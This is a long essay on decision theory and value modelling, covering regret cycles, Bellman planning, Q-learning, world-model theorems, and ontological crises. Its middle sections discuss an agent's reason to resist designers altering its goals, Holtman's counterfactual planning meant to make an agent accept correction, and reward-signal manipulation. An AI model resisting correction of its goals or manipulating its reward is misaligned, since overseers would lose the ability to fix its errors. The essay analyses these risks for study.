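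The doctor's rule counts patients but ignores how much each one gains or loses, so being saved from death counts the same as being spared nausea. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities instead, which can't produce a cycle. If the utilities are the numbers from 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5, but other utilities that keep the same order can make either strong antibiotics or no treatment the best option.

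Koch and colleagues trace the cycle to how the doctor gets from a counterfactual utility to a ranking of treatments. They distinguish two ways, which they call projections:

- **Menu-dependent.** She scores each option only against the others currently on offer. Regret theory does this, and so does a doctor who compares treatments two at a time.
- **Context-dependent.** She scores each option against a fixed list of options, whether or not all of them are on offer.

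The context-dependent projection always gives a transitive ranking. Suppose the doctor scores each treatment by the expected number of the other two that it beats, and the potential outcomes are independent. The scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1.00 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak antibiotics. This removes the cycle, but the ranking now depends on which options are included. If she removes "no treatment", weak antibiotics beat strong ones by 7/12 to 5/12. To choose between the two antibiotics, she has to decide whether to compare them with an option she may already have ruled out.

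The menu-dependent projection seems closer to ordinary regret, since Ann regrets turning down the offers she had, not every job on some fixed list. But if her utility doesn't depend on how the options are labelled, her ranking is guaranteed to be transitive only if she can write the utility in this form:

value = utility of the chosen option's outcome + a term that is the same whichever option she chooses

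The second term can't affect her choice, so she chooses as she would without regret. An agent whose regret does affect her pairwise choices can therefore choose in a cycle over some set of options.

### What an experiment can measure

Counterfactual utilities also require information that experiments don't normally provide. A trial of the two antidotes would show that 1/6 of patients die with the old one and 1/7 with the new one, but not how far these groups overlap. Let h be the share of patients whom the old antidote would save and the new one would kill. The switch saves 1/42 more patients than it kills, so its score is:

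0.5 × (h + 1/42) − h = 1/84 − h/2

The doctor should switch if h is below 1/42. Independence implies h is 5/42, but the trial results are compatible with any value from 0 to 1/7, so they don't determine whether she should switch. A test for the two genetic conditions would settle the question in this case, but for most treatments nobody knows of such a test.

Data on patients' characteristics can narrow the range. So can an assumption that patients who do well under one treatment would also do well under the other, but Sawant and Stensrud point out that no experiment can verify it. Some statisticians reject the whole approach for reasons like this. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, quoted by Koch and colleagues, call it "dangerously misguided".

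A trial can always determine the expected score if the utility is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate terms, one for each treatment's potential outcome. For example, a doctor could value treatment A more when treatment C does badly, provided she doesn't care whether A helps the same patients C fails. Koch and colleagues report that no other kind of counterfactual utility lets a trial determine the expected score for every population.

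With two treatments, an additive utility always leads to the same recommendations as some standard utility, but with three or more it can lead to recommendations that no standard utility would. So a doctor who has two treatments and wants a utility that trials can always evaluate can make every decision without considering what would have happened to her patients under the other treatment.

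## How planners compute the value of imagined states

Ann valued working at a thriving new firm at 80. But a job lasts for years, and its value depends on what happens in those years and what she does next. A planner has to work out values like this from its world model, its representation of the world's states and how they change.

### Looking ahead

A planner can decide what to do as follows:

1. Identify the current state.
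2. List the actions available in it.
3. Use the world model to predict each action's successors, meaning the states it could lead to, and their probabilities.
4. Work out the value of each successor.
5. Choose the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later value.

A state here is the agent's situation at a particular step. It can depend on what Ann does, unlike the columns of her original table.

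Valuing the successors is the hard part, because each one's value depends on its own successors, and so on. The Bellman equation, from the mathematician Richard Bellman, handles this by relating the value of every state to the values of the states that can come next:

V(s) = the maximum, over all actions a, of [R(s, a) + γ × the sum, over all states s′, of P(s′ given s and a) × V(s′)]

- s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is a possible next state.
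- V(s) is the value of being in s for an agent that makes the best choices from then on.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, which measures how good that step is in itself.
- P(s′ given s and a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, where the agent intervenes on its action and doesn't treat it as evidence. These transition probabilities are the core of the world model.
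- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay.

Suppose each year in Ann's old job is worth 1 to her, on a new scale. She could leave to take a one-year course, which is worth 0 to her but is certain to lead to a job worth 2 a year. Her discount factor is 0.9. To keep the sums simple, suppose both jobs last forever.

The value of the new job, V, is 2 for the first year plus 0.9 times the value of still having it a year later. So V = 2 + 0.9V, which gives V = 20. If she leaves, she gets 0 for the first year and then has the new job, so leaving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. If she stays for good, she gets 1 every year, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so she should leave.

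Ann could also stay for one more year and then leave, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. The Bellman equation compares this option with leaving now, because V assumes that she makes the best choice at every later step. The old job would be worth 10 if she could never leave it, but it is worth 18 because of where she can go from there. So even the value of her present state, computed this way, depends on a hypothetical state.

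The result also depends on how much she discounts the future. With a discount factor below 0.5, the year without reward would outweigh everything after it, and she should stay.

### Values stored from experience

Ann had never had the new job, but she could work out that it was worth 20 because she had a correct model of where the course leads and what the job is like. Other agents have no such model and learn values only from what happens to them.

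Q-learning is a standard method of this kind. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, uses it to introduce reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves its choices by acting and receiving rewards. The agent stores a number, Q(s, a), for each action in each state, and updates it after taking that action:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × the highest Q in the next state − old Q(s, a)]

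The learning rate α determines how much each experience changes the stored number. The formula contains no transition probabilities because the agent observes which state comes next.

Suppose Ann learns this way, with every Q starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.5. After a year in her old job, her value for staying is 0.5, and over the years it approaches 10. Her value for leaving stays at zero because she has never left, so if she always takes the action with the highest value, she will never leave. A common remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time.

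Even after she leaves once, her value for leaving stays at zero, because the course pays nothing and she has no value yet for the new job. Her value for the new job then rises to 1 after a year, 1.95 after two, and eventually 20. But she can update her value for leaving only if she returns to the old job and leaves again. That would raise it to 9, still below the 10 for staying, and she would have to leave once more to raise it to 13.5. Starting with high values for untried actions would make her leave sooner, but she would be just as eager to try a disastrous job.

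This kind of learner weakens the argument that choosing requires an agent to imagine what its options would lead to. It has a value for each option it rejects, as Bacon's argument about deliberation requires, but that value summarizes past results, so the agent doesn't have to represent the state that option would lead to.

The disadvantage of relying on stored values is greatest when something changes. If Ann hears that the new job will now be worth only 1 a year, she can use her model to recalculate the value of leaving as 9, and she stays. A learner that had stored 18 would keep using that value until it had left and received the lower reward. Many methods combine stored values with a model. Aronowitz explains that an agent with a model can revise its values along a whole future trajectory before it acts.

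### Ice cream after a pickle

In an example from Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition*, an agent wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend offers one if the agent eats a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle would achieve the goal, but it isn't a good plan, because ice cream is much less enjoyable straight after a pickle.

The value of a goal in isolation doesn't determine the value of a plan that reaches it. Suppose ice cream is normally worth 5 and a pickle −1. Adding these gives a value of 4 for a plan to eat the pickle and then the ice cream. But if ice cream after a pickle is worth only 0.5, the plan is worth −0.5, and the agent should reject it.

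Plans that are good individually can be bad in combination. Ann might have a good plan to buy a flat next to her old firm and a good plan to move to a firm in another city, but carrying out both would be a mistake. Pollock concludes that an agent has to evaluate all its plans together, and should adopt a new plan only after considering how it affects the rest.

An agent that could evaluate every possible course of action directly would seem to have no need for goals, but Pollock argues that no agent could do this in a realistic environment. Even if only 300 features of the world mattered and each had just two possible values, there would be 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰. By comparison, he cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. Goals make the problem manageable because the agent can use them to decide which plans to look for. A plan that achieves something valuable is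 probably worth having, unless its side effects are bad enough to outweigh the value of the goal.

Pollock uses the same numbers to argue that people can't be storing a ranking of all possible situations and consulting it. This argument supports Gaifman and Liu's account of how Savage's cook decides. He proposes that an agent stores numerical values for simple features and adds them up to evaluate a combination, storing a separate value only for exceptions, such as ice cream after a pickle. A few hundred numbers could then replace a ranking with 2³⁰⁰ entries. A ranking can't be compressed this way because positions in a ranking can't be added.

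His argument rules out an agent that keeps an entry for every state, but not one that uses the Bellman equation on a simplified model or estimates a state's value only when the state comes up. Such a planner can also account for the pickle if its states record what the agent has just eaten. Otherwise, "eating ice cream" is a single state with a single value, and the planner can't represent that the pickle spoils the ice cream.

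### Meat or dairy

How an agent divides possibilities into states determines what it can assign values to. Aronowitz argues that this division, which she calls the state space, is part of what a person values. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer sees any significance in the rule that separates meat from dairy, but she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?" when she plans her lunch.

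That question can change what she eats, even if her tastes stay the same. Suppose a canteen serves four dishes, which she would enjoy as follows:

| | Spicy | Mild | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meat** | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| **Dairy** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | 7.5 | 3.5 | |

Suppose she chooses a category and takes whichever dish of that kind the canteen hands her. She would choose dairy, worth 6, if she asked "meat or dairy?", but a spicy dish, worth 7.5 on average, if she asked "spicy or mild?" In Jeffrey's theory, "meat" has a desirability of 5 whichever question she asks, because dividing the possibilities differently never changes a prospect's desirability. But the question determines which prospects she compares. An ideal agent could compare all four dishes at once, and Aronowitz limits her argument to agents that can't consider everything.

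How an agent divides the world into states also affects what it can learn. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes when a reward arrives but not what caused it. If Ann enjoys work only under a good manager but her states distinguish only between firms, she will attribute differences in her enjoyment to the firm. She will then learn a value for each firm but not for having a good manager.

Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former religious life. The example more clearly supports the weaker claim that we can't predict Masha's choices from her tastes and beliefs without knowing how she divides her options. Her question about lunch could be a habit she would happily drop if somebody pointed it out. Aronowitz notes that people also divide possibilities by things like the layout of buildings, which need not reflect anything they care about. If Masha resisted dropping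 the question, that would be better evidence that she still values the distinction.

### Whether competence requires a model

A learner can choose without a model. However, in *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, even if nobody designed it to have a model. The conference version has the stronger title *General agents need world models*.

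The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent always observes the current state and never chooses at random.
- People can give the agent goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and later another, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
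- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

An observer can then recover a transition probability by giving the agent either-or goals and watching what it does first. Suppose a robot's attempts to pick up a cup succeed 70% of the time. The observer knows only that the robot is very good at achieving goals. She tells it to make ten attempts and lets it choose between two results, "at most r successes" or "more than r successes". The robot commits to one by moving left or right before it starts.

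If r is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so the best robot commits to more than six. If r is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it commits to at most seven. The observer can work out from this switch that each attempt succeeds with a probability between about 0.64 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, the range would be about 0.01 wide. She can reconstruct all the transition probabilities by repeating this for every state and action, without looking inside the robot.

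An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, which makes the estimate less precise. Writing p for the true probability, the theorem limits the error to:

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the robot always does at least 90% as well as possible on goals up to depth 101, the estimate for the cup is within 0.07 of the truth. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, the possible error is 0.005, nearly five times the probability, so the agent might treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

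Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the very next step, its behaviour places no useful limit on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Likewise, if Ann cared only about the coming year, she would stay, because 1 is more than 0, and she wouldn't need to know where the course leads.

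Long-term success at a single task isn't enough either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an observer learns about an environment from seeing a policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) that is optimal for one reward function. With n states and m actions, the observer learns n log m bits. With two states and two actions, that is 2 bits, far too few to specify the probabilities. The theorem therefore depends on the agent's generality as well as its foresight.

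### Objections and extensions

The assumption about failure rates is demanding because it covers every goal up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent chooses by the current state and goal alone and is not perfectly optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails at it more often than that. This doesn't refute the theorem, which covers agents that are competent up to a limited depth. But it undermines the suggestion that we could recover an arbitrarily accurate model from such an agent by using deeper and deeper goals.

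Lu and colleagues propose certifying an agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. An agent may complete most of its tasks with a completely wrong model of parts of the environment it never relies on. Their main algorithm, as presented, takes the transition's true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it is better suited to testing an agent in a known environment than to exploring an unknown one.

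Another response is to require competence only on average. Richens and colleagues tested agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, but the recovered model was still fairly accurate as long as the average failure rate was low. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for average performance that also allows agents to choose at random, and confirms that one-step goals don't require an accurate model.

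When the agent can't observe everything, the result depends on how the goals are stated. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. In the proof, the agent's best method is to commit to the more likely result and then wander at random until it has made enough attempts.

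Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to the agent's observations, an agent that always observed the same thing could be optimal without any model. He also warns that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for slowness, since wandering at random would no longer be a good method. The discount factor in the Bellman equation penalizes slowness, so we can't assume that his extension covers ordinary planners in partly hidden environments.

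*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that isn't told which of several environments it is in. Suppose a robot reaches the same junction in two buildings, and has to turn left in one and right in the other. To do well in both, it must remember something that distinguishes them. But that could be a single fact, such as the colour of the front door, which wouldn't let the robot predict anything else about either building. Yamin and colleagues can recover transition probabilities from the agent's memory only by also assuming that the memory contains enough information to value many further goals, each of which tests a one-step prediction.

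### What the agent does with the model

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but, as Richens and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. An agent that looked up its actions in a table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem's assumptions. An observer could recover the transition probabilities from its behaviour, but the agent would never predict or value a successor state. Such a table would be far too large to build for a realistic environment, which makes it more plausible that real agents store the information in a compact form they can calculate with, although this argument rests on limited memory rather than on the theorem.

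Some later work draws a stronger conclusion from the result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a language model that simulates the environments AI agents work in, cites it as showing that world models should be seen "not merely as useful but as necessary" for general-purpose agents. Whether this is right depends on what counts as having a world model. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers apply the term to learned simulators and video generators, and even an action policy can count as implicitly containing a model. The theorem establishes the claim in that last sense, but it doesn't show whether the agent imagines anything.

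*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that predicting the next state gives an agent no new evidence, because the agent calculates the prediction from information it already has. In principle, an agent that estimates the expected reward directly from that information can choose just as well. The proof compares ideal decision rules, not networks of the same size, so imagining the intermediate states may still help an agent with limited computing power.

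The recovered model also doesn't determine counterfactuals in the strict sense, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Nayebi shows that even perfect transition probabilities are generally not enough for this. If each hand succeeds 70% of the time and the robot drops the cup with its left, the model doesn't determine whether the right hand would have dropped it too. A trial of the two snakebite antidotes would leave the same kind of question unanswered. An agent can therefore plan well without having any view about what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

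### A pill for contentment

Planners evaluate future states with a utility function, and so far Ann's has stayed the same. Suppose that before she decides about the course, somebody offers her a pill that would make her content with her old job. After taking it, she would value each year in that job at 3 instead of 1. She would still value the new job at 2 a year, so she would stay where she is.

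Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ways of evaluating such a change. Applied to Ann, they give different answers:

| How Ann evaluates her future | Taking the pill | Refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| By the values she will have at the time | 30 | 18 |
| By her present values, assuming she will always act on them | 18 | 18 |
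| By her present values, predicting how the pill will change her choices | 10 | 18 |

If Ann judges by her later values, she takes the pill, because 3 a year forever is worth 30. But this reasoning would favour almost any pill that made her easier to please. A pill that made her value staring at a wall at 100 a year would be worth 1,000, and she should prefer it to anything she now cares about.

If she judges by her present values but overlooks how the pill will affect her choices, she expects to take the course with or without it. She is then indifferent to the pill and might swallow it for a small payment. If she predicts that she will stay in the old job after taking the pill, she sees that she would lose 8 by her present values, and refuses. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of the change and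 judges them by its current utility function.

This seems the right rule for a planner, since Ann's plan is meant to bring about what she values now. She can still choose to change under this rule. If she already cared about being content and valued that at an extra 1 a year, the pill would be worth 20 by her present values, and she should take it. She might also welcome an education that would change her tastes because she thinks it would improve them. But the rule gives her no reason to accept an improvement that doesn't count as one by her present values.

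It also gives her a reason to resist being changed by others. Ann would give up anything worth less than 8 to stop somebody from slipping the pill into her coffee. That is reasonable for a person, but it would be a problem in a machine whose designers wanted to correct a mistake in its goals.

### Planning in a different world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes that a machine make its plans in a world that deliberately differs from the real one. The machine learns about the real world as usual, then constructs this planning world, finds the action with the highest expected utility there, and performs the same action in reality.

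He builds these worlds from diagrams in which arrows show what depends on what. One diagram represents a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. To make a counterfactual version, he copies the diagram and replaces the red die with one that has a six on every side. If the green die lands the same way in both worlds, the counterfactual score is higher unless the real red die shows a six, so the probability that it is higher is 5/6. For an agent, he changes things like how long the world lasts or what can happen to the agent's goals.

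In one of his designs, the machine plans with a short time horizon. Suppose Ann planned as if the world would end in two years. Staying would be worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and leaving 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so she would stay. With a horizon of three years, staying would be worth 2.71 and leaving 3.42, so she would leave. She doesn't have to believe that the world will end in either case. Her beliefs about the real world are accurate, but she uses a different world to calculate values. A machine that planned this way would have less reason to pursue long schemes that its designers hadn't foreseen.

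Another design has an input terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function while it runs. Holtman wants to suppress the agent's incentive to interfere with this process. The equivalent for Ann would be to plan as if the pill had no effect on her. Taking it and refusing it would both be worth 18, so she would neither seek nor resist it. Holtman intends this indifference, which was an oversight in the earlier calculation.

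The drawback is that the agent's plans may not suit what will actually happen. Ann might pay for her course in advance, take the pill when it is offered, and never attend. An agent that planned for the real world would have foreseen the waste, but it would also have had a reason to refuse the pill.

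## Values defined on a model of the world, and changes to the model

The pill would have changed what Ann valued without changing what she believed. New beliefs can also affect her values. Her utility function assigns numbers to the states in her world model, so if she replaces that model with a better one, the function may not assign numbers to the new states.

### Coarse models and wrong ones

According to the wiki page *Values*, an agent's values must ultimately be specified in terms of its world model, which is usually very simplified. A model can fail by being too coarse or wrong.

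Suppose Ann's model has a single state for working at a thriving firm, which she values at 80. In her industry, a quarter of thriving firms overwork their staff. She would value a job at one of those at 50 and a job at any of the others at 90, so 80 is the right average. She then considers a firm in another industry, where three quarters of thriving firms overwork their staff. The right average there is 60, but she still uses 80. If her credence that the firm is thriving is 0.7, and a job there is worth 20 if it isn't, she values moving at 62 when it is really worth 48. She therefore leaves her current job, which is worth 55.

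In this case, Ann's values are clear and only her model needs more detail. A wrong model causes a deeper problem, because the thing she values may not exist.

An agent could avoid both problems by valuing only its own observations, which remain the same kind of thing however its model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, for example, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc (2011) objects in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment. The reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may find a way to manipulate it. Ann would also object to valuing only her observations, since she wants her friends to be happy and not just to look happy to her.

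### Ghosts and strangers

A latent variable is one that a model infers rather than observes directly. Trees, other people's moods and the health of a firm are latent variables in Ann's model. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly functions of such variables, and that this makes it hard to say what it would mean for someone's values to be satisfied.

The inputs to a person's values seem to be the real states of things like trees and people, as defined in that person's model of the world. The values don't depend only on the person's estimates of those states, because people care about how things really are. They don't take complete physical descriptions of the world as inputs either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. But some of the things in a person's model may not exist. Wentworth gives the example of someone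 who wants ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world could satisfy or frustrate this wish.

The pointers problem is to work out what it means for the latent variables in a given model to correspond to things in the world, or in another agent's model, and which things they correspond to. The problem is most pressing when a helper has a better model than the person they want to help. The helper will make bad predictions if they use the person's model, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person cares about.

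Asking the person doesn't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One of the worlds contains a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world too high. If they show it only through news broadcasts, the AI may learn that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. The AI could ask the person to rank its actions instead, but then the person would have to predict their effects.

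Observing people's choices isn't enough to determine their values either. People choose based on what they believe, so their choices can't reveal how they would value facts they are mistaken about. Ann also values the happiness of strangers she will never affect, but we can't learn from her choices how much she values it.

Ghosts are an extreme case, because most of what people care about is probably more like trees. Wentworth points out that "tree" corresponds to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and that even an alien with a very different model could use one tree to predict things about another. But when a concept does fail, comparing the old and new models won't determine what should replace it. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts might start to care about how people remember the dead, or might stop worrying, and which response is right seems to depend on why he cared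 about ghosts.

### Walking or running home

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed building a person's utility function out of much smaller pieces. He starts from the observation that people compare hypothetical states by thinking about a few features and ignoring the rest.

In *Partial preferences and models*, he divides the variables that describe a world into foreground variables, which the person is thinking about, and background variables. If y is a setting of the foreground and z a setting of the background, then y + z is a world. A person has a partial preference for y₁ over y₂ if:

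for every z in the background range, y₁ + z is a better world than y₂ + z

Someone deciding whether to walk or run home might consider how tired he is and how he would look to other people, but he doesn't consider Sweden's GDP or the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft. These facts are irrelevant only while they stay within a normal range, since he would run if Voyager 2 were about to land on him. This restriction makes Armstrong's condition easier to meet than von Wright's, which required a preference to hold in every unrelated circumstance.

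The definition compares only two settings at a time, so it can't express the thought that the more people smile, the better the world is. Armstrong replaced it with a more general one, in which a partial preference is any transitive ranking of some of the worlds. The ranking can leave many pairs of worlds unranked.

He looks for these preferences in people's mental models because he thinks behaviour can't determine what someone prefers, even if we favour simple explanations. He presents this as a choice about how to define preferences, not as a conclusion that follows from the facts.

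### One-step hypotheticals

At any given moment, a person uses very few of these mental models. While Ann thinks about her salary, she has no view in mind about whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, though she would form one if a friend asked. Armstrong uses the term "one-step hypothetical" for a brief event, such as the friend's question, an email or something on television, that would cause a person to consider a model and judge the states in it, even if only silently.

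He requires the prompt to be short and the first of its kind in perhaps a week. Otherwise, a questioner could lead her step by step to almost any conclusion. Nobody could give her every possible prompt, so an AI would have to estimate how she would react. Her preferences are therefore hypothetical in two ways. They rank states that may never exist, and she would make most of these rankings only if somebody asked.

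Some questions are too complicated to reveal a single preference. Armstrong imagines a relic threatened by the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could save it, with a 10% chance that all of them would die. He considers the relic's history, the feelings of believers, the ages of the firefighters and the risks they have agreed to take. He counts each of these smaller judgements as a partial preference, but not the final verdict, which combines them.

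An AI would then combine the partial preferences into a utility function roughly as follows:

1. Group similar partial preferences and extend each group to cover all worlds, still judging them only by the features it concerns.
2. Weight each one by how strongly the person holds it, with less weight for judgements about extreme or unfamiliar situations.
3. Adjust the weights to reflect the person's preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.
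4. Add up the weighted results.

This procedure can handle contradictory preferences, because adding them together produces a compromise. Armstrong admits that many of the details are arbitrary. He aims for an adequate utility function and doesn't think there is a uniquely correct one.

### Adding copies of a world

Armstrong illustrated the first steps with a toy model. If a person ranks n + 1 worlds, the model assigns them utilities of −n, −n + 2 and so on up to n. Worlds the person hasn't ranked get zero.

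Suppose Ann ranks four worlds in which she stays, A < B < C < D, and three in which she moves, X < Y < Z, but has never compared the two groups. A commenter on the model pointed out that if we add two copies of X, each with one atom in a slightly different place, and Ann very slightly prefers the original, the second ranking becomes X″ < X′ < X < Y < Z.

| World | Utility before | Utility after |
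|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 |
| B | −1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| X″ | | −4 |
| X′ | | −2 |
| X | −2 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 4 |

D is better than Z before the change but worse afterwards, although Ann has learned nothing about either. The model counts every step in a ranking as equally large, so adding tiny steps at the bottom raises everything above them.

Armstrong replied that each partial preference represents a single mental model, in which every step has the same weight. A preference about one atom belongs to a different mental model and should have its own, very low weight. The model behind X < Y < Z presumably doesn't include single atoms, so X and both copies get −2. If the preference about atoms has a weight of 0.01, it adds −0.02, 0 and 0.02 to these values, making them −2.02, −2 and −1.98. Z stays at 2, below D.

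The commenter also suggested making the gaps in a ranking depend on the strength of each comparison, and Armstrong liked the idea. That change alone wouldn't prevent the reversal, because the toy model also fixes the distance from the bottom of a ranking to the top at twice the number of steps. The ranking with Z would still cover 8 units, compared with 6 for the one with D, and Z would still come out ahead.

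Armstrong's first reply is therefore the better one, but it requires us to know which distinctions belong to the same mental model. As with Masha's lunch, the result depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, and a list of her rankings doesn't contain that information.

Another commenter noticed that the toy model doesn't distinguish good worlds from bad ones if the person has ranked them separately. She might think that when everyone's basic needs are met, more social connection is better, and that if she were very poor, she would rather live in a country with a good safety net. Both rankings centre on zero, so the average comfortable world gets the same utility as the average world of extreme poverty. Armstrong answered that the person also prefers comfort to poverty, and that adding this third preference separates them. This works only if one of the prompts happens to make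 her compare the two.

### When the question creates the preference

One-step hypotheticals are supposed to reveal preferences a person already has. A common objection is that people often construct a preference when asked, and that the result depends on how the question is phrased.

In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the highest price they would pay. Students whose numbers were above the median named prices 57% to 107% higher than the others did. Yet more than 95% of the students valued a cordless keyboard above a trackball, and an expensive wine above an ordinary one. Later replications have found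 a weaker effect of the digits on prices.

The students ranked similar products fairly consistently, but an arbitrary number strongly influenced how much they would pay. This is awkward for Armstrong, who needs the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

Armstrong accepts part of the objection. He expects answers to one-step hypotheticals to contradict each other, depending on phrasing and timing, more often than answers to everyday questions do. But he doesn't expect them to be random, and he thinks the pattern of which questions lead to which answers is informative about the person. A commenter also worried that people would give an arbitrary answer and then stick to it to seem consistent. Armstrong replied that this doesn't matter, because the AI only estimates how a person would react and doesn't ask her all those questions.

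That deals with the worry about consistency, but it doesn't determine how much anything is worth. If Ann would pay $20 for a keyboard after hearing a low number and $40 after hearing a high one, her answers give us two prices. To get one utility from them, we have to decide how much weight to give each way of asking. If we weighted all possible questions equally, adding many similar questions with high numbers would raise the average, much as adding copies of X raised Z.

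### Utilities fitted to language models

Language models can answer far more hypothetical questions than a person can. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, so that a larger gap in utility meant a more reliable choice. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. On open-ended questions, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

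Later work has confirmed the fit but questioned the conclusion. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, but reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new outcomes. It used seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared each version with 30 other outcomes. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 met this standard in 25% to 54% of cases without reasoning and 58% to 74% with it, and the middle size did best. The standard is strict, since one small drop counts as a failure, but the results show that a good fit to a fixed list is weak evidence of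 values that apply beyond it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

### A corridor with an extra place

All these methods assume that the states stay the same while we assign values to them. When an agent replaces its model and its utility function is no longer well defined, it faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model contains. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic or don't appear at all, it needs a new definition of its goal.

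de Blanc proposes translating each new state back into the old model and using the old utilities. The translation can be uncertain, so he describes it with probabilities. If φ(t given s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t, then:

new utility(s) = the sum, over all old states t, of φ(t given s) × old utility(t)

To find φ, he also uses a second translation, ψ, from the old model to the new one. He looks for the pair that best allows each model to imitate the other:

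- **Effects of actions.** Translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action would do, and translate the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction.
- **Observations.** Corresponding states should lead the agent to expect the same observations.

A computer searches for the φ and ψ that minimize the total mismatch. The search uses only how the states behave, not their names.

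de Blanc tried this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best translation that his program found, the two ends correspond to the old ends, the second place to the old second and the fourth to the old third. The middle place corresponds to the old second or third with a probability of about one half each. The new right end gets a utility of 1 and everywhere else gets 0, so the robot should still go to the right end. That seems correct.

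The choice of translation matters more if the robot also values the places in between. Suppose the four old places were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. We could use de Blanc's translation or stretch the old values evenly along the new corridor:

| Place in the new corridor | de Blanc's translation | Even stretching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.75 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 2 | 2.25 |
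| Fifth | 3 | 3 |

Now suppose the robot is in the second place and can either stay there or press a button that takes it to the right end with probability 0.3 and to the left end otherwise. Pressing the button is worth 0.9. The robot should stay if it uses de Blanc's translation and press the button if it uses even stretching.

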